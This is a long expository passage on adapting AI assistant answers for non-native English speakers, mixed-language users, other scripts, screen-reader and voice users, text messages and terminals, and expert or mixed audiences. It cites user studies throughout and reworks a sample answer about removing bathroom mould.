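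The study provides little evidence about comprehension. Each woman used the chatbot once, and all had at least basic English. Teng and Choo recorded the women's impressions but did not test what they had understood, and someone who has followed only half of a long reply can still think it is correct.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, in *Lost in Translation* (September 2026), measured how the quality of someone's English affects the answers they get. They took real requests that people had written in Chinese and had a model translate each one into several English versions of varying quality. Each version had a level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 models whose weights anyone can download, and another model graded the answers.

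Requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get answers that were weaker in the same ways, though the answers did not copy the requests' spelling and grammar mistakes. For each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's English, answer quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

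Part of this gap may come from missing information rather than poor English. The lowest level for content called for vague or off-topic ideas, so some of the poor requests probably left out details the model needed. The grading model was given a good translation of the original request, so it could mark an answer down for lacking details that the answering model never received. The requests were also machine-made imitations of learners' English, all translated from Chinese and all about writing tasks. Other researchers have studied a different problem and found that models are less accurate when told that the user is not a native speaker.

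The right level of English depends on who will read the text. If someone who writes in simple English asks about mould, an equally simple reply may suit them. If they ask for an email to their landlord about the mould, simple or badly organised English could weaken the complaint. The assistant should write the email in fluent English and explain it to the user in easier words or in their own language.

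### Which language to reply in

People who mix languages seldom say which one they want back. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, looked at 335 conversations in Korean and English and found that only 45 specified the language of the reply. The researchers then asked native speakers which language they would expect in various cases. The results suggest a simple set of rules:

| Message | Language of the reply |
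|---|---|
| An English question with a few Korean words | English, because it supplies the grammar of the question |
| A Korean question about an English text | Korean |
| A Korean request to correct an English letter | English for the letter, Korean for any comments |
| A request that names a language | The language named |

The five models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, often broke these rules. They chose the expected language for 61–86% of questions with a few foreign words and for 58–68% of messages that gave an instruction in one language and a text in another. They almost always used the right language when the user named it, so their errors came from misjudging which language the user wanted rather than from being unable to write it. They tended to avoid English. For example, GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions that contained Chinese phrases.

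In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should consider how well the person knows each language as well as the latest message. A Korean speaker with limited English who asks a question mostly in English might do better with an explanation in Korean that keeps the English technical terms. Their test, PULSE, uses invented conversations with clues to how well each user knows a second language. Unless the user is fluent in both languages, the explanation should be mainly in their first language.

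Models did badly on this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed 63.2% of the time when it had to infer the user's level from the conversation, and 78.2% when it was told the level. A program that always copied the main language of the question would pass about 67% of the time. Jang and colleagues trained two smaller models to score above 85%. However, the test's rule for suitable replies is open to dispute. When 25 Korean–English bilinguals chose replies for the invented users, 29% of their choices broke it.

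People also have reasons for the language they choose. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Most of the students spoke the Creole with family and friends but preferred English with AI. In two short chats, they usually changed language between messages and rarely within one. One student wrote in the Creole, got a reply in Spanish and answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Spanish and the Creole made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of messages about local food and culture. The chatbot opened both chats in English and always began with university, so the topic may not explain the whole difference.

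The safest default is to reply in the main language of the latest request. If the person seems lost and has used another language earlier, the assistant can offer to switch in a sentence written in that language, such as *Mogę też odpowiedzieć po polsku* ("I can also answer in Polish"). Switching without asking would override a choice the person may have made for a good reason, such as wanting to show the answer to an employer. An answer in the person's first language is also not always easier to read, because models write less well in languages with little training text.

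### Formatting in other languages and scripts

Models carry much of their English formatting into other languages. *MDEval* (2025) scored how well models used Markdown in English and Chinese, and found little difference for most of them. Translated training data can also carry over English formatting. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a check that each translation kept the original's headings, bold type, number of list items and table size. This keeps translations from losing their structure, but it also reproduces the English answer's layout in the new language.

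Neither test asked readers whether the layout helped them. Numbered steps probably work in most languages, because people everywhere follow recipes and instructions. Some other features depend on the script:

- **Emphasis:** Chinese, Japanese and Arabic have no capital letters, and slanted type suits them badly. Bold type can blur complicated characters at small sizes.
- **Markdown:** In standard Markdown, bold type can fail in Chinese and Japanese when the bold text ends with a full stop and the next sentence follows without a space. The reader then sees the asterisks.
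- **Direction:** Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but English words and numbers inside them run from left to right. An app that sets the wrong direction can scramble a sentence or put a table's columns in the wrong order.

The app's developers have to fix the last two problems, and they need to test with real text in each script. When an important instruction in Arabic includes an English product name, the model can help by putting the name on its own line.

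It is harder to judge how direct an assistant should be. Teachers of writing have claimed since the 1960s that some cultures prefer to reach the main point gradually, but critics say these claims stereotype millions of writers. It is hard to find good tests of whether readers in different languages prefer, or better understand, an assistant's answer with the main point first. Until there are some, an assistant can keep the answer first in every language and adjust the politeness. French and German, for example, have formal and informal words for "you", and an assistant that picks the wrong one can sound rude or cold even when its advice is right. A warning about toxic gas should come first in any language, but a letter that the user will send to someone else should follow the customs of its language.

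## Answers that are heard or shown without formatting

A person listening to an answer can't look ahead to see how long it is or where the useful part begins. Someone reading it in a text message or terminal window can look ahead, but the headings and bold type may be missing or show up as raw Markdown symbols. In both cases, the answer has to make sense without some of its formatting.

### From question to spoken answer

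On a computer, a screen-reader user typically goes through five stages.

1. **Send the question.** The screen reader stays in the message box, so the person hears nothing about the reply unless the app announces it.
2. **Wait.** A well-built app announces that the assistant is writing, and later that it has finished.
3. **Hear the answer for the first time.** Some apps have the screen reader speak a new answer automatically. It usually speaks the text as one continuous string without mentioning headings or lists. The person can stop it but can't jump around in it.
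4. **Go back over the answer.** The person leaves the message box and moves through the page with the keyboard. Arrow keys read the next line or character. In JAWS and NVDA, two widely used screen readers for Windows, H jumps to the next heading, L to the next list, I to the next list item and T to the next table. In NVDA, K jumps to the next link.
5. **Reply.** The person has to find the message box again, usually by pressing E.

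An answer therefore has to be easy to follow on first hearing, which depends almost entirely on wording and order, and easy to go back to, which headings and lists help with.

Most assistants also stream their answers, showing a few words at a time as the model writes. If the app announces every fragment, the screen reader may break up sentences or interrupt itself, but if the app waits until the end, the user hears nothing while a long answer is being written. A sensible compromise is for the app to announce that the assistant is writing and then send the text to the screen reader in whole paragraphs.

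Early chat apps were hard to use with a screen reader. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024), Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind and visually impaired people who used ChatGPT and similar tools at the start of 2024. ChatGPT had unlabelled buttons, no proper headings for moving between messages and no announcement when an answer was complete. Some participants moved between messages by jumping to the small picture beside each one, which the screen reader announced as "graphic". One copied every answer into a notepad and read it there.

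*A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) compared four tools. Three blind experts, each with more than 20 years' experience with screen readers, tried the same tasks in each tool. ChatGPT had already added headings and announcements by then.

| Tool | Heard while it writes | Heard when it finishes | Way back to an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
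| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT is generating a response" | The whole answer | Headings reading "You said" and "ChatGPT said" |
| Copilot | Nothing | The whole answer | Headings reading "You said" and "Copilot said" |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded" | Headings containing each question |
| Perplexity | Sometimes "Pending" | Nothing | Searching the page for the word "Response" |

Gemini's headings were the most useful because they were the person's questions, so a list of them showed what each answer was about. In all four tools, getting back to an answer took many keystrokes. Lighthouse, an automated checker, still gave all four pages accessibility scores above 90%, so a developer relying on it would have had little warning of these problems. The companies have probably changed their apps since, and three experts can't represent beginners. But any developer can repeat the test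 in a few minutes by turning off the display, sending a question and listening.

### What the mould answer sounds like

The exact words depend on the screen reader and its settings. Someone going back over the original mould answer would hear roughly this:

| Part of the answer | What the listener hears |
|---|---|
| A heading | "Heading level 3, Choosing a cleaner" |
| The table | "Table with 5 rows and 4 columns. Row 1, column 1, Cleaner. Column 2, Suitable surfaces…" and so on through 20 cells |
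| Bold type | "Warning: Never mix bleach…", in the same voice as everything else |
| A warning-sign emoji, if the model had added one | "Warning, Warning: Never mix bleach…" |
| Bold type that the app failed to convert | "Star star Wait star star for the time shown above" |

The table causes the most trouble. A listener can move down the "Leave for" column and hear "No wait", "1 hour", "10 minutes", "10 minutes". Markdown marks only the top row as headers, so unless the app also treats the first column as headers, the screen reader may not announce which cleaner each time belongs to. Someone who lost their place by one row could leave bleach on the wall for an hour.

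Most screen readers don't announce bold type unless the user turns that on. Listeners can still recognize the warning about toxic gas, but only because it begins with the word "Warning". Screen readers do speak the name of each emoji, so putting a sponge emoji before each of the four cleaning steps would add the word "sponge" four times.

If the app shows the Markdown unconverted, the text includes 28 asterisks around the seven bold words and 30 vertical bars in the table. Some settings skip these symbols, but the table cells then run together as "White vinegar Painted walls, ceramic tiles 1 hour Damages natural stone".

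The answer has about 160 words and takes a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking speed. The warning starts after about 120 words. Experienced users often listen much faster.

### The mould answer, rewritten for listening

Suppose someone writes, "I'm blind and use a screen reader. How do I get mould off my bathroom wall?"

> Use washing-up liquid and warm water on a small patch. Do not add bleach. Bleach mixed with vinegar, ammonia or another cleaner can release toxic gas. If the patch is larger than about one square metre, consider hiring a professional.
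>
> #### Steps
>
> 1. Open a window or turn on the fan.
> 2. Put on rubber gloves, goggles and a mask.
> 3. Scrub the patch with a stiff brush and the soapy water.
> 4. Rinse the wall until it no longer feels slippery.
> 5. Dry the wall with a towel.
>
> To stop the mould coming back, run the fan after every shower and repair any leaks. If you want to check the result, send me a photo of the dry wall, though I may miss faint marks.
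>
> #### Other cleaners
>
> Use one at a time, and rinse the wall before you change to another.
>
> - White vinegar works on painted walls and ceramic tiles. Leave it for 1 hour. It damages natural stone.
> - Diluted bleach works on tiles and other non-porous surfaces. Leave it for 10 minutes. It discolours fabric.
> - Hydrogen peroxide (3%) works on tiles and grout. Leave it for 10 minutes. It may lighten colours.

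The listener now hears the whole warning about bleach within the first 26 words. When they go back, the screen reader announces a list of five items, so they know how much is coming. Each item in the second list starts with the name of a cleaner and contains everything about it, so someone looking for bleach can press I until they hear the word and know that the time that follows is for bleach.

Step 4 gives a check that works by touch. The photo is a weaker check, because image descriptions can be wrong. One of Adnin and Das's participants had a raincoat with a pattern of clouds and raindrops, and Be My AI, a tool that describes photos, described the pattern as hearts and stars. The answer therefore includes a warning that the assistant may miss something.

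This version keeps all the facts in the table, but some readers would still prefer the table, particularly for comparing many products on many features. Studies that test tables against lists in chat answers are hard to find. Turning a layout into words also has limits. In *Touching or Chatting* (2026), He, McCracken and colleagues taught 12 blind and low-vision people two complicated types of chart. Text and a chatbot alone worked poorly for questions about shape and position, and participants preferred to have a 3D-printed model as well.

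### What blind users want from an answer

*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of preferences. It reports interviews with 14 blind people about getting help with computer problems, all of whom used both AI tools and online forums for blind users. They valued forum advice because it came from people who had had the same problem, but listening to a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes, and the solution was often scattered across several posts. AI tools answered at once but sometimes described buttons or menus that didn't exist. A blind person has to go through the whole window to find out that a button isn't there, which a sighted person can simply see.

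Ten of the 14 wanted structured, step-by-step answers from AI tools instead of long conversational paragraphs. One said that lists make it possible to jump around, while "a giant block of text is almost impossible to skim". Five said they forgot later actions while carrying out the first because the tools had ignored a request for steps and put several actions into one sentence. Four complained of long answers that buried the important steps in background, even after they had asked for something short.

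The same 14 people all considered headings crucial for getting around a long forum thread. But they also found that announcements such as "heading level 2", "link" and "button" cluttered what they heard and made it easy to lose track of the conversation.

Some of their worst problems came from the instructions themselves, not the layout. AI tools told them to "click the green button" after they had said they were blind, or gave instructions for an iPhone's screen reader to someone using JAWS on Windows. Eight of them wanted the assistant to fit its instructions to their particular screen reader and browser. Someone who volunteers the name of their screen reader is therefore often asking for the right keyboard commands, which an assistant doesn't provide by only removing tables.

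These interviews were about fixing computers, where people have to follow steps in order, so they are weaker evidence about how to explain a pension or compare two holidays. Nearly all the participants were intermediate or expert screen-reader users, and beginners may not know the keyboard shortcuts that make headings useful.

*AskEase*, an assistant from Microsoft Research, applies several of these preferences. It writes a numbered list with one action per item, names the keys to press and avoids purely visual descriptions. The user can move through the list with "previous step" and "next step" shortcuts without leaving the program they are using. In *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 12 blind people tried unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel, two with AskEase and two with their usual tools, mostly chat assistants and search engines. Within 20 minutes, they completed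 an average of 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. Eight of the 12 completed neither task with their usual tools.

The difference is large, but it can't all be due to the format. AskEase also had access to the screen, the screen reader's most recent speech and the software's documentation. Participants using other assistants had to describe their situation, and only two mentioned a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. The best evidence for the format itself is that people often used it to go back over instructions, pressing "previous step" an average of 20 times per session, compared with 29 for "next step".

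Participants also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Most liked getting one short solution, but one wanted to hear all the possible solutions to learn from them. Another didn't know whether "Alt+H, N" meant pressing the keys together or one after the other, though experienced users would recognise this standard notation. The instruction "Press Alt and H together, then press N" takes a second longer to hear but avoids this confusion.

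### Testing the advice to avoid formatting

Developers are often told to avoid formatting for screen-reader users. This is right for decoration and for headings in short answers. Emoji, rows of dashes and scattered bold words either add noise or are skipped. A two-sentence reply needs no headings. Each heading adds about three spoken words, such as "heading level 3", so the five headings in the original mould answer add about 15 words to its 160 or so.

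The advice is wrong for longer answers. In a 1,000-word answer, a heading that lets a listener skip 300 words saves them nearly two minutes at an ordinary speaking speed. An answer written entirely in paragraphs, as Anthropic's April 2026 prompt requested for most explanations, may sound natural the first time but has no headings to jump to when the listener goes back. Cutting words is the best response to the complaints about long answers, because removing the headings leaves an answer just as long and harder to search.

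Some people prefer plain text, like the person who read every answer in a notepad. Plain text has no buttons or links in the way, and it is easy to check character by character, which matters for a password or a line of code. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, has an "accessible view" that shows each answer in plain text. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), 16 screen-reader users, 13 of them totally blind, learned to use Copilot and then worked with it for two weeks. Copilot helped them write and understand code, and build visual interfaces that would otherwise have been difficult for them. But they still found it hard to review its output, switch between several views and keep track of what it was doing. A plain-text view can make an answer easier to read, but it also adds another view to switch to.

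Ideally, the model writes a structured answer and the app offers a plain version of it, so that people who want plain text can have it and people who navigate by heading keep the headings. The structure should come from the model because an app can easily remove headings and list marks but can't reliably add them to a block of text.

One objection to both versions is that listeners don't need to navigate if they can ask another question. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 blind and low-vision screen-reader users. Each person explored two invented worlds, each described in 25 linked documents. For one world, they read the documents, with headings, links and diagrams they could touch. For the other, they questioned a chatbot that had the documents. Afterwards they described what they had learned, and the researchers drew it as a map of topics.

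| Average per person | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Documents visited | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Topics in the map | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Errors in the map | 3.3 | 6.0 |

People learned more and made fewer mistakes with the documents than with the chatbot. Eleven of the 16 learned more from the documents, but ten thought they had learned more from the chatbot. Overall preference was split about evenly. The chatbot was better for finding a particular fact and for connecting facts from different documents.

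The comparison slightly favours the documents. Opening a document counted as a visit, while a chatbot answer had to cover at least five consecutive sentences from a document to count as one. The diagrams may also have helped people remember. Neither point easily explains why people made nearly twice as many errors with the chatbot.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. One didn't know what to ask the chatbot because they didn't know what information it had. Another liked being told that there were 25 documents, which "gave me an idea of what I was getting into". An assistant can give some idea of what is coming by beginning a long answer with a one-sentence outline, such as "The three causes of damp are leaks, condensation and water from the ground." After a short answer, it can name any details it left out and offer to provide them.

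### Voice replies

In a voice conversation, the person can't look back at an earlier part of an answer as they could on a page. They have to ask the assistant to repeat it.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec had separate guidance for voice. In the standard voice mode, one program turned the user's speech into text for the model, and another read the model's written reply aloud. In the advanced mode, the model took in and produced sound directly. A system message to the model identified which mode was in use.

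OpenAI wanted spoken replies to be conversational, with little repetition and no unnecessary elaboration. The model should usually answer a single, clear question directly, without asking a follow-up question. When it had many possible suggestions, it should give a short overview and ask whether the person wanted more. In OpenAI's example about planning a birthday party, the bad reply was a bulleted list of seven topics, and the good reply mentioned four topics in one sentence and offered a detailed list. If someone interrupted by accident, the model should continue from where it had stopped.

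Spoken answers could be long when the question called for it. When a request asked for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, the approved answer ran to five paragraphs, and a one-paragraph summary failed. In speech, phrases replace headings and numbers. The approved answer introduced its first cause with "Nationalism is a good place to start" and its conclusion with "So".

The weakness of giving an overview first is that a warning may end up in the part the person never asks for. A spoken answer to the mould question should therefore include it at once:

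> For a small patch, scrub it with washing-up liquid and warm water. Don't add bleach, because it can give off toxic gas when it mixes with other cleaners. Shall I take you through it step by step?

The closing question is justified here because few people can remember all the steps of the procedure after hearing them once. If the person agrees, the assistant should give one step and wait, as it would for someone who finds reading hard. It should put web addresses and long reference numbers on a screen or in a message, since hardly anyone can write them down while listening.

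These voice rules may not have survived the October 2026 revision, but developers can put the same instructions in their own system prompts.

### Text messages, messaging apps and terminals

Other channels keep some of the layout and lose the rest.

| Channel | Headings and bold | Numbered steps | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | Appear as raw marks | Work | Unreadable |
| WhatsApp | No headings; bold needs one asterisk on each side, where Markdown uses two | Work | Unreadable |
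| Terminal | Appear as raw marks unless the program converts them | Work | Readable only if the window is wide enough |
| Voice | Disappear, or the listener hears the symbols | Work if the model uses words such as "first" and "then" | Unusable |

An answer keeps its wording and order when it is read aloud or shown without formatting. A quick test for any answer is to delete all the formatting marks and read the rest aloud. If a warning no longer stands out, or it is no longer clear what a number refers to, the model has relied on layout to convey meaning that it should put into words.

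Text messages also have a length limit. A standard message holds 160 characters, but a single emoji cuts this to 70, because the phone has to switch to a larger character set. Phones join longer messages together, though some people pay for each part. This reply to the mould question has 155 characters:

> Never mix bleach with another cleaner. It can make toxic gas. For a small patch of mould, use washing-up liquid and water. Reply STEPS for what to do next.

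Sending a second message is usually better than leaving out small words to fit all the steps into 160 characters. The model could have written "Open window, wear gloves, scrub, rinse, dry", but that would be harder for people using a second language to understand, and it omits the goggles and mask.

A terminal is a window in which people control a computer by typing commands, and several AI tools for programmers run in one. Markdown marks a short command by putting a backtick on each side. Many terminals run whatever is between a pair of backticks and use the result, so someone who copies the backticks with the command may run something they didn't intend. An assistant should therefore put each command on its own line with nothing around it. Terminals are also hard to use with a screen reader because their output has no headings or lists to jump between, so a drawn table or a progress bar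 made of symbols can be very tiresome to hear.

### Dividing the work between model and app

The model is responsible for everything that remains when the answer is reduced to plain text. It has to put the answer and any warning first, make each list item complete on its own, identify buttons by their labels instead of their colour or position, and stop when it has said enough. It also has to use heading markup for headings.

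The app is responsible for delivering the answer. On a web page, it should produce real headings and lists, announce new answers, and treat the first column of a table as headers where that makes sense. It should also provide one key to reach the latest answer and another to return to the message box. Each "Copy" button needs a label that identifies the answer it copies. None of the four tools in the 2025 evaluation had such labels. For other channels, the app should convert or remove any marks the channel can't show.

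The developer also has to tell the model how its replies will be delivered. Markdown was the default in the 2025 Model Spec, so a developer who connected a model to a text-message service without saying so would have sent people messages with asterisks around the words meant to be bold. A short instruction in the system prompt prevents this: "Your replies are sent as text messages. Use plain text and keep each reply under 160 characters unless safety information needs more."

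A website normally can't detect a screen reader, so it can't pass that information to the model. The model therefore has to write every web answer so that it works whether people read it on screen or hear it read aloud. This means leaving out emoji and some tables, but little else that sighted readers would miss.

Some features depend on both the software and how the model writes its answer. AskEase's "next step" key is simple software, but it helps only because the model puts one action in each list item. If the model wrote "Open Settings, choose Accessibility and change the option" as a single step, the key would skip past all three actions.

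## Writing for experts and mixed audiences

Research on teaching suggests that explanations that help beginners can leave knowledgeable people understanding less, which is called the expertise reversal effect. This is a reason not to have an assistant explain everything to everyone, even though some unneeded advice is easy to skip. A building surveyor reading the mould answer on a screen, for example, can skip the advice about gloves in a second.

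### Why explanations can hinder experts

The usual explanation of the effect starts with working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. New information fills it quickly, but someone who knows a subject can treat many familiar details as one unit (Kalyuga, 2007, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*). A surveyor who reads "thermal bridge" recalls the whole idea at once. If three sentences of explanation follow, the surveyor has to match them against what they already know, which uses working memory they need for the rest of the answer. A beginner needs those sentences to understand the rest.

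Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller demonstrated the effect in 1998 with trainees learning from electrical wiring diagrams, only some of which had explanations written into them. The table gives the difference in test scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A plus sign means the explanations helped.

| Test | Beginners | After intensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and troubleshooting | +1.67 | −0.44 |
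| Finding faults | +1.89 | −0.88 |

The samples were small, with 17 people in the first comparison and 30 in the second. After training, people also rated the bare diagrams easier to learn from.

Another 1998 experiment in Kalyuga's review is closer to what an assistant does. Yeung and colleagues put definitions of unfamiliar words either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words (+0.30), and university students understood it better with the glossary (−0.53). Age alone may not explain the difference, because there was a similar pattern among eighth-graders, where stronger students did better with the glossary (−0.53) and students in remedial English classes did very slightly better with definitions above the words (+0.13).

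Extra explanation can help or hurt knowledgeable readers, depending on the task. McNamara and colleagues found in 1996 that readers who knew the subject solved problems and drew conclusions better with a bare science text than with a fuller one. When the questions covered only what the text stated, the fuller version helped everyone. Like Crossley and colleagues, McNamara argued that gaps make knowledgeable readers think harder. That is useful to a student but less so to a surveyor who wants a figure.

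According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, the most recent meta-analysis (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) pools 60 studies of almost 6,000 people. Students with little knowledge learned more when teachers gave them more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students with a lot of knowledge learned more with less support, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the knowledgeable students given less support scored above the average of those given more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

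There is little evidence from AI-generated material. *SLATE* (2026), a test of AI-made slides for language teaching, reports that several sets of slides lowered scores that were already high, and attributes this to expertise reversal. However, high scores also tend to fall on a second test because luck contributed to the first.

Nearly all of this research concerns lessons, not quick answers to practical questions. Kalyuga expects the most harm when people can't avoid the redundant material. A surveyor reading a screen can usually skip it, but a blind chemist listening to an answer has to hear each definition before what comes next.

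### Why experts still want plain wording

Studies of lawyers suggest that the expertise reversal effect does not justify dense, technical prose for experts. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested 105 American lawyers on contract extracts in traditional legal language and in plain English, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports that the lawyers recalled about 45% of the traditional extracts and over 50% of the plain ones. In an earlier study, non-lawyers had recalled about 38% of the traditional extracts and 45–50% of the plain ones, so the traditional wording cancelled out most of the advantage of legal training. A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as better and just as enforceable.

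The contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams objects in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams Drafting) that the traditional extracts were unusually bad. One contained "scienter", which Adams found in only 13 contracts filed with the US financial regulator over 60 days, while 3,742 contained "negligence". The extract he examined also left out phrases such as "time of the essence", which many lawyers keep because they believe the exact words have legal consequences. The experiments therefore show that lawyers dislike convoluted writing, but not that they would give up terms they rely on.

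In *The Public Speaks*, Trudeau (2012) asked 376 people to choose between plain and traditional versions of 11 passages. People with law degrees chose the plain version more often than people without a bachelor's degree, but not on every question.

| Plain version, with the alternative in brackets | No bachelor's degree | Law degree |
|---|---|---|
| "The court dismissed the case" ("The case was dismissed by the court") | 62% | 88.5% |
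| "Under the statute" ("Pursuant to the statute") | 85% | 69% |
| "among other things" ("inter alia") | 100% | 88.5% |
| A legal term with an explanation (the term alone) | 79% | 76% |
| Average of all 11 | 76.5% | 86% |

The law graduates' stronger preference for plain English was largely a preference for simpler sentence structure. In each of the four questions that tested the active voice, they chose it more often than other people did, by more than 20 percentage points. In the two pairs that differed only in a legal phrase, they chose the legal phrase more often than other people did, though most still chose the plain one. Trudeau suggests that some lawyers may see a slight difference in meaning between "under" and "pursuant to".

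The result for explanations seems to contradict the advice to leave them out for experts, but the survey was about how lawyers should write to clients, so the law graduates may have been choosing for clients rather than themselves. Only 61 law graduates took part, and Trudeau recruited people partly by asking contacts to forward the survey. *Use clear language*, draft guidance for the British government's website, claims more broadly that people prefer plain English more as their knowledge becomes more specialised. If that claim comes from Trudeau's survey, which also found an 80% preference for plain English, it goes too far, because the survey measured education and included specialists in only one field.

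Plain wording can also become too casual. Flammer (2011), in *Writing to Persuade Judges*, sent 800 American judges a traditional legal argument and one of two plain versions, and 292 replied. Of those who received the standard plain version, 66% preferred it to the original. Only 58% preferred the chattier version, which had many contractions, and Flammer suspects the contractions reduced its support. Both plain versions were also much shorter than the original, so some judges may have preferred them for their brevity.

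The research on teaching and the research on lawyers fit together because they concern different features of a text. Experts need fewer explanations and often want exact terms, but a tangled sentence is hard for them too. An earlier study by the same team found that the biggest obstacle in contracts was long definitions in the middle of sentences, according to MIT News. Such a definition gives an expert redundant information and also interrupts the sentence. For example:

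| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Definition in the middle | "Thermal bridges, which are places where heat escapes through a wall faster than it does elsewhere, are the first thing to check." |
| Everyday words | "First check for places where heat escapes faster." |
| For an expert | "Check for thermal bridges first." |

The everyday version is easy to read, but a surveyor has to work out whether it means a thermal bridge, a draught or missing insulation. The expert version is the shortest and most precise. It also counts as plain language by ISO's definition, because its intended reader can use it.

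### A procedure for expert answers

1. **Lead with the result.** Give the diagnosis, number or recommendation before the background. Slides from the University of Washington (2018) quote advice that experts scan text, dislike long introductions and appreciate summaries and subheadings.
2. **Keep the technical terms.** Put them in short, active sentences, as Defra's *Inclusive, clear language*, guidance from the UK environment department, recommends.
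3. **State the assumptions and limits.** An expert needs them to judge whether the result applies to the case in hand.
4. **Cut definitions and routine steps.** Keep a warning if a slip could injure someone.
5. **Offer the derivation.** Say what it would show, so that the expert can decide whether to ask for it.

The third step often adds text, so an expert's answer isn't always shorter than a beginner's. It spends its words on different things.

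### The mould answer for a building surveyor

A surveyor might ask, "I'm surveying a 1930s house in England. Mould keeps coming back on an outside wall in the bathroom. What's causing it, and how should it be treated?"

> The most likely cause is surface condensation, if the mould is on the coldest parts of the wall. The mould will return if surface RH keeps rising above about 80%.
>
> I recommend that you:
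>
> 1. Rule out plumbing leaks, failed sealant and penetrating damp.
> 2. Measure the surface temperature factor: fRsi = (surface − outdoor) ÷ (indoor − outdoor). A value below 0.75 suggests a thermal bridge or poor insulation.
> 3. Measure the extract rate. An intermittent bathroom fan should manage at least 15 l/s.
> 4. Warn whoever cleans the wall never to mix bleach with another cleaner, because it can release toxic gas. Detergent is suitable for painted plaster, and diluted bleach for tiles.
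>
> This assumes steady, cold weather with the heating on. Spot readings of fRsi are unreliable if the sun has been on the wall or the outdoor temperature has changed quickly.
>
> I can show how fRsi relates to surface RH, or compare ways to insulate this wall.

The answer doesn't spell out "RH" (relative humidity) or explain condensation. It includes the formula for fRsi because the surveyor needs to know which three temperatures to measure. At 20 °C indoors, 5 °C outdoors and 15 °C on the wall, fRsi is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, so mould is a risk. If the surveyor accepted the offer in the last line, the assistant could explain that air at 20 °C and 58% relative humidity reaches 80% where it cools to 15 °C against the wall.

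The revised answer no longer mentions gloves and goggles, which a surveyor should already know about, but it keeps the bleach warning because the surveyor may pass the cleaning advice to a tenant who doesn't know the danger.

### Experts outside their own field

Kalyuga defines expertise as fluency in a particular kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. A surveyor asking about drug interactions can follow long answers and difficult reasoning but needs the medical terms explained.

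Many questions span more than one field. A lung specialist might ask, "Could the mould in our bathroom be making my son's asthma worse, and how do I get rid of it?" The assistant can use "sensitisation" without explaining it, but should say what "non-porous" means. Kalyuga likewise recommends giving people with partial knowledge guidance only on what is unfamiliar. An assistant should therefore decide term by term whether to explain, instead of writing the whole answer at one level.

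Even an expert can misread a word that their field uses differently. A statistician may take a "significant" leak to mean one unlikely to be due to chance, and a doctor may read "acute" as sudden when the writer meant severe. Because the word is familiar, the reader has no reason to ask what it means. It is safer to choose another word or add a short explanation.

### One answer for several readers

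An assistant often writes something that the user will pass on. Suppose the surveyor asks for one note about a damp flat to send to the tenant, the landlord and a builder:

> The mould in flat 4 comes from condensation on a cold wall, not from a leak. The wall needs insulation.
>
> #### Tenant
>
> Run the fan after every shower. Do not mix bleach with any other cleaner, because the mixture can make toxic gas. Clean off the mould with washing-up liquid and water.
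>
> #### Landlord
>
> Please approve the insulation. Cleaning alone will not stop the mould coming back.
>
> #### Builder
>
> fRsi is 0.67 at the north-east corner. Insulate the window reveals too, or mould may form there.

The first two sentences are for everyone. *Use clear language* similarly asks writers to make sure anyone can tell what a specialist text is about. The headings then let each reader find their own part, and only the builder's part contains technical terms.

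An assistant can't tailor its wording to each reader if everyone has to read the same passage, such as a shared safety procedure. Yeung's results suggest that definitions beside the words would suit beginners and a glossary would suit experts. The assistant should usually put the definitions beside the words, because reading an unnecessary definition takes experts little effort, while a beginner who misunderstands a safety term could get hurt.

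An assistant can also write a separate version for each reader, which used to be impractical for most human writers. But separate versions can contradict each other, and nobody will notice if each person sees only their own. The assistant should write them all from one list of facts and check each version against it.

### Layered answers

When an assistant doesn't know how much the reader knows, it can give a short answer first and more detail on request. Designers call this progressive disclosure. In a chat, the reader can ask for the detail or open a collapsed section. The slider that Panigrahi and August tested instead replaces the whole answer with an easier or harder one.

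*Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) describes a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. Each section starts collapsed, showing its title, a short summary and the number of sources it cites. A full report takes 2.5 minutes to produce on average, but people can start reading the first section after about 50 seconds.

It is hard to find tests that compare how well people understand layered AI answers and complete ones. The nearest evidence is people's opinions of tools that use layers. Participants in *LearnMate^2* (2026), a study of an AI helper for online courses, liked getting a limited answer first and being able to go deeper. They also valued that the helper based its answers on the course material, so their approval wasn't only for the layers.

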